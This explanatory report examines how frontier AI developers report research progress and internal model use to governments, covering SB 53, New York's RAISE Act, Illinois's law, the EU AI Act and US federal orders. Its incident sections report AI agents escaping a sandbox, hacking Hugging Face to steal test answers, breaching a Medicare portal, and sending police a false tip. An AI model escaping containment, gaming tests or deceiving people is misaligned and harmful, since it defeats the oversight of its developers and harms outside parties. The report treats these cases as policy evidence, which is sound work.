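# Confidential reporting of frontier AI research progress to government

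## What would it mean to report AI research progress to government in confidence?

Under confidential reporting of AI research progress, the companies that build the most capable AI models must tell a public authority how their research is going, and the authority may not publish what it learns or share it freely. State and European laws already impose parts of this duty. The open questions are whether governments should require more and whether the reports should stay secret.

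The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Laws usually identify them by how much money they spend or earn and by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common legal threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

### From training to release

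A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text and other data, some of it written by earlier models, and then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Engineers save snapshots during training, and staff can start working with an early snapshot before the final version exists. Using a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment. The company may release the model to customers later, or not at all.

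Researchers define internal deployment differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) includes only systems that a developer uses exclusively in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, meaning work that materially shapes its research or infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. The wider definition suits a reporting duty better, because a model can keep doing research inside the company after it goes on sale.

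Someone who sees only released models learns about the research late and sees a different version of it. Users complain about a released model, academics and rivals study it, and journalists write about it. An internal model gets none of this scrutiny, as Kwon and Casper point out, so officials cannot tell on their own which internal systems exist or what they do. Staff may also work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it launch training runs or edit the company's code. Because internal models help build the next ones, decisions that nobody outside the company can see determine what the public gets later.

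Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public account of the model's abilities and risks, dates the start of internal use to February 24, 2026. Early signs in training had worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before opening it to staff at large, which it had never done before. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but offered it only to selected partners for defensive work, because in tests it had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff were using the model widely for research, model training and security, in some settings without frequent human involvement. In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. General customers got Fable 5, which has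 safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted.

OpenAI's case, which ran from late August into October 2026, is odder because the public heard about the model almost at once. Training began on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On September 1, the company's staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and they set the new model to work on those still open. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had resolved whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, according to OpenAI's chronology, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. OpenAI published the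 proof on September 8, eleven days after training began.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the same model on 372 problems on October 6 and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. The company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, according to Constantin's count from its repository in *OpenAI maths release* (2026). Nobody outside the company could use the model yet. OpenAI's October 6 announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, said only that the company was working to release it responsibly.

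Mathematicians had already objected to companies testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot access. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI, an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, asked the companies to stop. If they continued, it asked them to publish the model's name, the prompts, the time and cost, and the number of comparable problems on which the model had failed. The number of failures matters well beyond mathematics, because a list of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

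Outsiders can know that a model exists and still know little about the research. OpenAI's October announcement included estimates of computing cost and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but no figure for how much of OpenAI's own AI research the model was doing.

### Research progress and AI R&D automation

That missing figure is part of "research progress," which here means what a developer's unreleased models can do, how fast that is changing, and how much of the developer's research is done by AI. The last of these is the extent of AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments.

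The automation of AI research is a matter of degree. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls AI research "automated" wherever AI speeds it up, and "fully automated" only when AI systems run the entire process. It divides the necessary skills into software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and research taste (deciding which experiments are worth trying). The evidence of rapid improvement is clearer for engineering than for taste. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set March 2028 as the target for a true automated researcher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be building its own successors within one or two years.

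Fist and colleagues see two main reasons for a government to care. The first is that faster research would produce dangerous abilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences, and could reduce human oversight of the work. The second is the power a company would gain if its internal models pulled far ahead of anything on sale, giving it an advantage in business, hacking or persuasion that nobody else could match. Fist and colleagues concede that these risks are hard to evaluate on present evidence. That uncertainty supports a reporting duty more than it undermines one, because the companies hold much of the missing evidence.

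Anthropic faced this problem when it had to explain why Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend. One of its policy thresholds is AI research automation that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, and it credited the gains to human researchers. Its best evidence came from interviews with the people who had made the advances. But the forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes the system card as saying that this was also the evidence Anthropic was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive research. Readers of the public document had to take the company's word, whereas a regulator bound to secrecy could have asked to see those details.

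### Incident reports, tests and licences

People often run a duty to report progress together with other kinds of oversight that work quite differently.

Unlike an incident report, which follows an event such as the theft of a model or loss of control over it, a progress report is due even when nothing has gone wrong. The most important progress report a government receives might describe a month in which every experiment succeeded. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress since July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents separately within 72 hours.

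Government testing lets officials or their experts examine the model itself. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, who assessed it for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Such tests can measure what a model does when asked to hack a network, but they don't show how many of the company's experiments the model designed last month or whether a person checked its changes to the training code.

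Licensing goes furthest, because the developer needs permission before it may act. Under a pure reporting duty, a company can train, use and release whatever it likes as long as it tells the authority. A government would need a new legal power to refuse permission, although critics of reporting sometimes treat it as a hidden form of licensing. The government could use what it learns from the reports to argue for licensing later.

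### Who could be told

A legislature has four broad options. It can impose no duty and rely on what companies volunteer. It can require companies only to publish, so that officials read the same document as everyone else. It can require them only to report to government in confidence. Or it can require tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and a regulator or vetted outsider gets the detail.

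Charnock and colleagues favour the tiered arrangement, in which the public gets high-level or redacted summaries while regulators and trusted third parties get the sensitive details. Anthropic already does something similar voluntarily. It cut passages from the public version of its Mythos risk report, some to prevent misuse and some to protect commercial secrets, and promised to show the missing text to certain external reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. Fist and colleagues lean towards publication and would reserve only particularly sensitive information for the government. They would leave most of this publication voluntary, including companies' automation figures, and want legal mandates to cover risk management and related matters.

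"Telling the government" can also mean several things, depending on who opens the envelope:

- A regulator can compare one company's filings with another's and, if the law allows, punish a false one.
- A security agency has practice in guarding secrets and can judge whether foreign spies are after the same information, but outsiders have little chance of finding out what it did with a report.
- A legislature can change the law. It is also a place where secrets are hard to keep.
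- A vetted outside examiner can check a company's account against its records. David Rein of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues.
- The public includes voters, journalists and independent scientists, and also every rival company and foreign state.

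Government could learn about research progress from its own staff as well as from written reports. Fist and colleagues propose letting CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, station staff inside the companies, where they could notice things that the reporting forms don't cover.

### From March to September

Suppose an invented company, Alder, gives its researchers a new model on March 2. By March 20 the model is doing most of the company's research. It picks most of the experiments, then codes and runs them, while people review the results. Over the spring it does much of the work of building a successor, which the company starts using internally in June. Alder releases the original model on September 15. Suppose also that any reporting law requires a quarterly filing within 30 days of the quarter's end, plus a material-change report within 15 days of a significant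 development.

Without a duty to report, Alder's managers and researchers know about the model in March, but officials learn of it before the release only if Alder or an employee decides to tell them. On September 15, everyone can try the model and read what Alder has chosen to publish about it. By then the model has been at work for six months and its successor for about three. Alder never has to disclose whether people or AI did the research.

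If the law requires only publication, its effect depends on what triggers the duty. If the trigger is release, the public and the government both wait until September, and the law does nothing about the gap. If a material change is enough, Alder must publish by April 4, and the regulator, the press, Alder's competitors and foreign intelligence services all get the same information on the same day. Alder's lawyers will have drafted the disclosure with the competitors in mind, so it might say very little beyond the fact that AI now carries out most research tasks.

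If reporting were only confidential, the regulator would receive a fuller document by April 4, including the share of experiments the model chose, the computing power it used and the rules for human review. The second-quarter filing, due on July 30, would cover Alder's second model, so the regulator would know about it almost seven weeks before the public could use the first. Competitors would not see either filing, and legislators or a security agency would see them only if the law named them as recipients or let the regulator share. When the first model was released in September, the public would have no way of knowing that officials had followed it since spring, or whether they had done anything about it.

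Under tiered disclosure, the regulator gets the same April report, and an outside examiner might spend part of May checking Alder's figures against its logs. The public gets a short summary, perhaps after a few weeks' delay, stating that an internal model now does most of the research and that the regulator holds the details. Competitors learn that Alder has automated most of its research, but not how. This still leaves a commercial problem, because that fact may be the most valuable part. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal use could push rivals to speed up their own automation. Where a public summary would encourage such a race, they would send the information only to regulators or to third parties under confidentiality agreements.

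When reports are due matters about as much as who reads them. Without the material-change report, the regulator would learn of a shift on March 20 by April 30. A shift on April 2 would fall into the next quarter, so the filing would not be due until July 30, almost four months later. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at every major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

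The example is also simpler than a real case would be, because Alder knows on March 20 that its model does most of the research. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that the model had made major research contributions on its own, but those claims did not hold up when the company investigated them. Under a strict 15-day deadline, the company would have had to report some of them to the government before anyone had checked them.

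## What do state and European laws already make developers report?

If Alder were a real company with enough revenue, California would already require it to file a confidential report for the quarter in which its new model took over most of the research, but Alder could probably write that report without mentioning the change.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois delays some duties by another year. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of the largest models in August 2026. All of these rules require developers to report accidents and their own assessments of severe risks, but none requires them to report how fast their research is moving.

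### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before and then convened a group of experts to develop a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

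A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it measures and limits catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

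The confidential part is a quarterly filing to the state's Office of Emergency Services, in which the company must summarize "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its frontier models. The company can choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the office.

That phrase narrows the duty, since the office gets only a summary and the assessment itself stays with the company. The duty covers "any" assessment, but the statute sets no minimum for how many assessments a company does or what they cover. The framework provides an indirect check, because it must describe how the company assesses risk from internal use, and a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law. *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) points out that the statute does not define "internal use."

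"Catastrophic risk" has a very specific one. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm also has to come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
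- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal-use assessments. Late amendments replaced publication with the confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

Every frontier developer, large or not, has a separate duty to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The form has four items: the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

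The public cannot get any of these filings through a records request. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, although CalMatters (2025) noted that even these recipients may get redacted versions. The clause that permits this sharing doesn't mention the quarterly summaries, which are California's only regular account of unreleased models. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, so they are the hardest filings for the state to pass to anyone who could act on them.

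The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act copies California's definitions and most of its duties. The Act's text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same training and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The two states' laws differ mainly in who receives the reports and what the recipients can do with them.

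In New York, developers file with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. It needs the office's agreement to submit its quarterly summaries on a different schedule, whereas in California it only has to announce the change. The New York office may share the summaries with other government bodies, and the shared summaries stay exempt from records requests.

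New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to pay a share of the office's costs, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

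Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Developers there will report them to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and large developers will submit confidential risk assessments every three months or on another agreed schedule, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028, as the start date for both the audits and the duty to have a framework. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

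### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European rules cover more companies because their threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that any company that has trained a model above that level and deployed it in the EU must meet the Act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Act sets these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it must prove compliance another way and may face more requests for information.

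A signatory gives the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report covers what the model can do, how the company assessed its risks and what safeguards it applied. It must also describe how the company uses or expects to use the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

This duty comes closer than any other existing one to requiring developers to report AI R&D automation, but it lets them report late. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Alder could therefore wait until September to describe what its model had been doing since March. The Code also calls for a description rather than a measurement, so a statement such as "we use the model to write and run experiments" might be enough.

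The Code has stricter rules on reporting incidents than the state laws. Kodama and Chen list deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports must include an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures.

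Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Enforcement from August 2026 |
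| Companies covered | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Frontier developers; most duties only for large ones | Training above 10^25 operations, with a model on the EU market |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general also gets incident reports | AI Office |
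| Regular confidential filing | Quarterly summary of any internal-use risk assessment | Same as California | Quarterly internal-use risk assessment | Model report at release, with later updates |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Publication | Framework; risk summaries at release | Same as California | Framework; risk summaries at release | Summaries, where needed to manage risk |
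| Secrecy of filings | Exempt from records requests; no provision for sharing quarterly summaries | Exempt from records requests; office may share with other agencies | Quarterly assessments confidential | Officials bound to confidentiality |

### What the filings leave out

California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that legislation was needed to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research", but the law's reporting sections don't do this.

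For its first-quarter filing, Alder's risk team assesses the new model and concludes that it is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, attack a network on its own or escape the company's control. Alder sends California a summary of that conclusion. The summary can be accurate and complete under the law without mentioning that the model chose most of the experiments in late March, how much computing power it used, or whether the work went twice as fast as before, because none of these facts is a catastrophic risk in itself.

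A company whose published framework includes a threshold for AI research automation, as Anthropic's does, has to follow the framework and so assess its models against that threshold. If the assessment covers risk from internal use, the company's quarterly summary to the state should mention the result. A company with no such threshold can leave the subject out. How much California learns about automation therefore depends on which dangers each company has decided to look for, and the most worried companies are likely to report the most.

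The filings are also hard to compare because they have no common measure. If one company reported that AI writes most of its code and another that its researchers save ten hours a week, the office could not tell which was further along. New York has an advantage here because the RAISE Act gives its new office the power to make rules. Nobody has yet tested whether that power covers requiring a standard set of questions about research.

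Employees could also tell the government about research progress. SB 53 protects staff who warn the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. Older California law protects all employees who report a violation of a statute, but a researcher who notices only that the model now runs the experiments has no violation to report.

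### The Hugging Face breach

The incident-reporting duties had their first serious test in July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reconstructs the incident and compares it with the state laws.

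OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, using agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a powerful unreleased model. It turned off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to take the answers to the test. As far as anyone knows, no human told them to do this.

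Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm: stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited.

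The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer, and a company can dispute each part of it:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The agents did bypass OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may just have used every means available, and public accounts don't establish whether they tried to hide it.
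- The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking skill on a set task, and apparently never planned for an attack on a real company, so this condition is probably met.
- The event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest part to satisfy, because a break-in with little damage is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

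The last point is more debatable than they acknowledge, because a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the three routes to catastrophe that SB 53 names, and the agents had just carried one out against a company that had no part in the test. But California said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

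A report would not have told officials much anyway. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, whether they were helpful-only versions, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. California's form has no questions about any of this. The European rules are better suited to such an incident because the Code explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches and requires a root-cause analysis, but the Commission could not yet enforce them in July.

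Two smaller incidents show a different weakness, the delay before others learn of an incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government heard about it only in September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, and that the incident came to light about two months later.

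SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force, and neither event clearly fits its definition. Neither caused an injury. The false tip misled, or could have misled, the police, but the law covers only deception of the developer. If Anthropic trained Haiku with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would have encouraged a report but not required one.

Even a prompt report would have gone to the California state government. SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell the victim, and its list of bodies that may receive a forwarded incident report doesn't include foreign governments or city police. Under the 24-hour rule, a report can go to the police, but only when a critical safety incident threatens someone's life or safety. Information might reach another country under the European rules, because Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with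 foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement.

### The first year of SB 53

It is hard to judge how well the quarterly summaries work because the law requires no public account of them. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. That report need not cover the summaries, so a company could file summaries with little detail and only a few officials would know.

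The most substantial study so far, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concentrates on how California should put SB 53 into effect. It describes the law as a way out of a dilemma, because acting too early can lock in bad rules and waiting for proof can leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence and gives government some means of checking it. The report calls this a critical first step, but says California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

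Since contributing to the study, one writer has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the study, but they suggest that few people have the expertise to write or read such reports.

California's response to the Hugging Face breach is more informative than any count of filings. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security and risks of its models. The state sued on November 16. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state therefore used its ordinary legal powers to obtain, or try to obtain,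 the important facts two months after the breach became public. A subpoena works only when officials already know there is something to ask about, and in this case they knew because Hugging Face and OpenAI had told them.

### Too much or too little

Critics who say the state laws require too much mostly object to duplication. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, calls the Act "another unique state standard" because its deadline and several other provisions differ from California's. A developer will soon have to deal with three state offices and the EU, and New York will charge it a fee. Davis Wright Tremaine, another firm, describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised and thinks they amount to a national standard in practice.

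Davis Wright Tremaine seems closer to the truth, because all three states define an incident identically and a company that can meet the 72-hour deadline can meet the 15-day one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the frameworks and release reports required in California and New York as identical too. Both laws let officials accept an equivalent federal incident report in place of the state's own. The extra paperwork is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

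Going further could cost more. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026, a month after the breach, the company asked the state to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI said that its own tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, pointed out that smaller competitors might be less able to absorb such costs. His concern is a fair one about mandatory monitoring and security, but it applies much less to a requirement that companies write down what they already know.

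Reporting requirements could also make companies less careful. If a company must report the results of its risk assessments but may decide how many to do, the safest legal course is to do fewer, or to do them badly. Arnold and Llerena raise this problem and propose minimum requirements for the assessments. They also acknowledge that a tight deadline can distract engineers who are still trying to stop an attack, so in such cases they would accept a brief notice first and a full report later.

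Their larger complaint is that the laws require too little information and require it too late. If a state requires a report only after mass casualties, the report will add nothing to what is already in the news. They would require companies to report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or reveal a security failure, whether or not anyone has been harmed. They also want regulators to have investigative powers, and they find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, since the federal government would need to know about surprising developments in AI research.

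The other gap is verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Illinois's audits may help from 2028, but an auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework will not necessarily ask how much of the company's research is done by AI.

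Newsom has since moved towards the critics. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which came out two days after the lawsuit. They include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. They also call for transparency into automated AI R&D and for authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Because these are still proposals, Alder could for now withhold its March figures.

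## What has the US federal government demanded, and what can it keep secret?

Federal officials were closer to asking for figures like Alder's in 2024 than they are now. Under President Joe Biden, the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act to question developers about their largest training runs, and planned to do so every quarter. President Donald Trump revoked the order behind that plan in January 2025. His administration has since relied on voluntary testing, a review framework it has shown to companies but not published, and, from October 2026, a demand for incident reports that it calls compulsory.

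### The 2023 order and the quarterly rule

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were training, or planned to train, a "dual-use foundation model", a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to let the president steer industry towards military needs. It temporarily defined the covered models by a threshold of 10^26 operations used in training, which state laws later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

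Companies had to tell the department what training they were doing or planning and who held the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also had to describe their security and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the machines were and how powerful they were.

*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January that the companies would soon start submitting their safety test results. The department ran a pilot survey that year and proposed a permanent rule in September. Under the rule, a company would notify the department each quarter if it had done a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials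 estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds.

Unlike any rule in force today, this one covered activities planned for the next six months. If Alder had planned in December to start training its model in January, it would have had to tell the department by January 15, before the model existed. Reporting under SB 53 starts from assessments of internal use, so California would receive nothing until Alder had a model to assess. The proposed federal questions were also broader than the state forms, covering anything about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities that raised national security concerns. The department could have used that clause to ask how much research Alder's models were doing, although the proposal didn't mention this.

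Critics objected mainly to the legal basis. In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI", where Republicans complained that Biden had used an emergency law for speeding up production to regulate a commercial product in peacetime. There were also practical doubts. Computing power is a rough guide to danger, because better methods let a smaller run produce an equally capable model. A single government file on the security of every leading developer would also attract spies, and the department invited comments on how to store the answers.

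The administration changed before the department could finish the rule. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and he repealed it on his first day back in office. The proposed rule never took effect, and no company made a quarterly filing. The department had collected only the first round of survey answers. The Defense Production Act protects those answers from publication, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were useful to the government.

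### Voluntary testing and the June 2026 order

After the revocation, the federal government depended on what companies agreed to show it. In 2024, CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their major models before and after release. Many other leading developers have since joined, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements left out some frontier developers and gave the public no account of the tests.

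Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 pushed the administration to do more. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model, under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

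The order doesn't mention internal deployment or the automation of research. If Alder took part and first gave outside users the model on its September 15 release date, the government's window would open on August 16 at the earliest. Officials would test whether the model could break into computers, but Alder would not have to explain what the model had been doing in the company's research since March.

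The order also rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing. An article in Just Security argues that the order could hardly have authorised it, since the president would need an existing or new statute to require permits, and the order invokes none for that purpose. The order cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" in general as its authority.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch in early July. Anthropic has since put a newer version of Fable on general sale, according to its November announcement.

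Export law normally stops goods and technology from leaving the country, but showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog says this law fits Anthropic's models poorly. The bureau that runs the controls has said that technology doesn't count as released merely because someone could access it, and in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

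*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the testing programme as an involuntary system of preapproval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress similarly calls it de facto licensing, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The episode also affects what companies are willing to report. CAISI and the export-control bureau both belong to the Commerce Department, so a developer that tells CAISI about a dangerous new ability is informing the department that can take its product off the market. Some companies will cooperate more closely out of fear, and others will look less hard for dangerous abilities in their models.

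### A framework that only companies have read

The agencies had until August 1 to work out the details of the June order, and the White House announced that they had met the deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Some details came out after officials met large technology companies on August 4. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the reviews would not cover cheaper models whose weights anyone can download.

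By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the big developers had read the rules, while the White House had left most open-source developers out of the preview. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the framework was still unpublished on October 13 and that outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In his Center for American Progress article, Conner warned that an administration working in secret could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company's release while letting a favoured rival go ahead. He presents both as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened.

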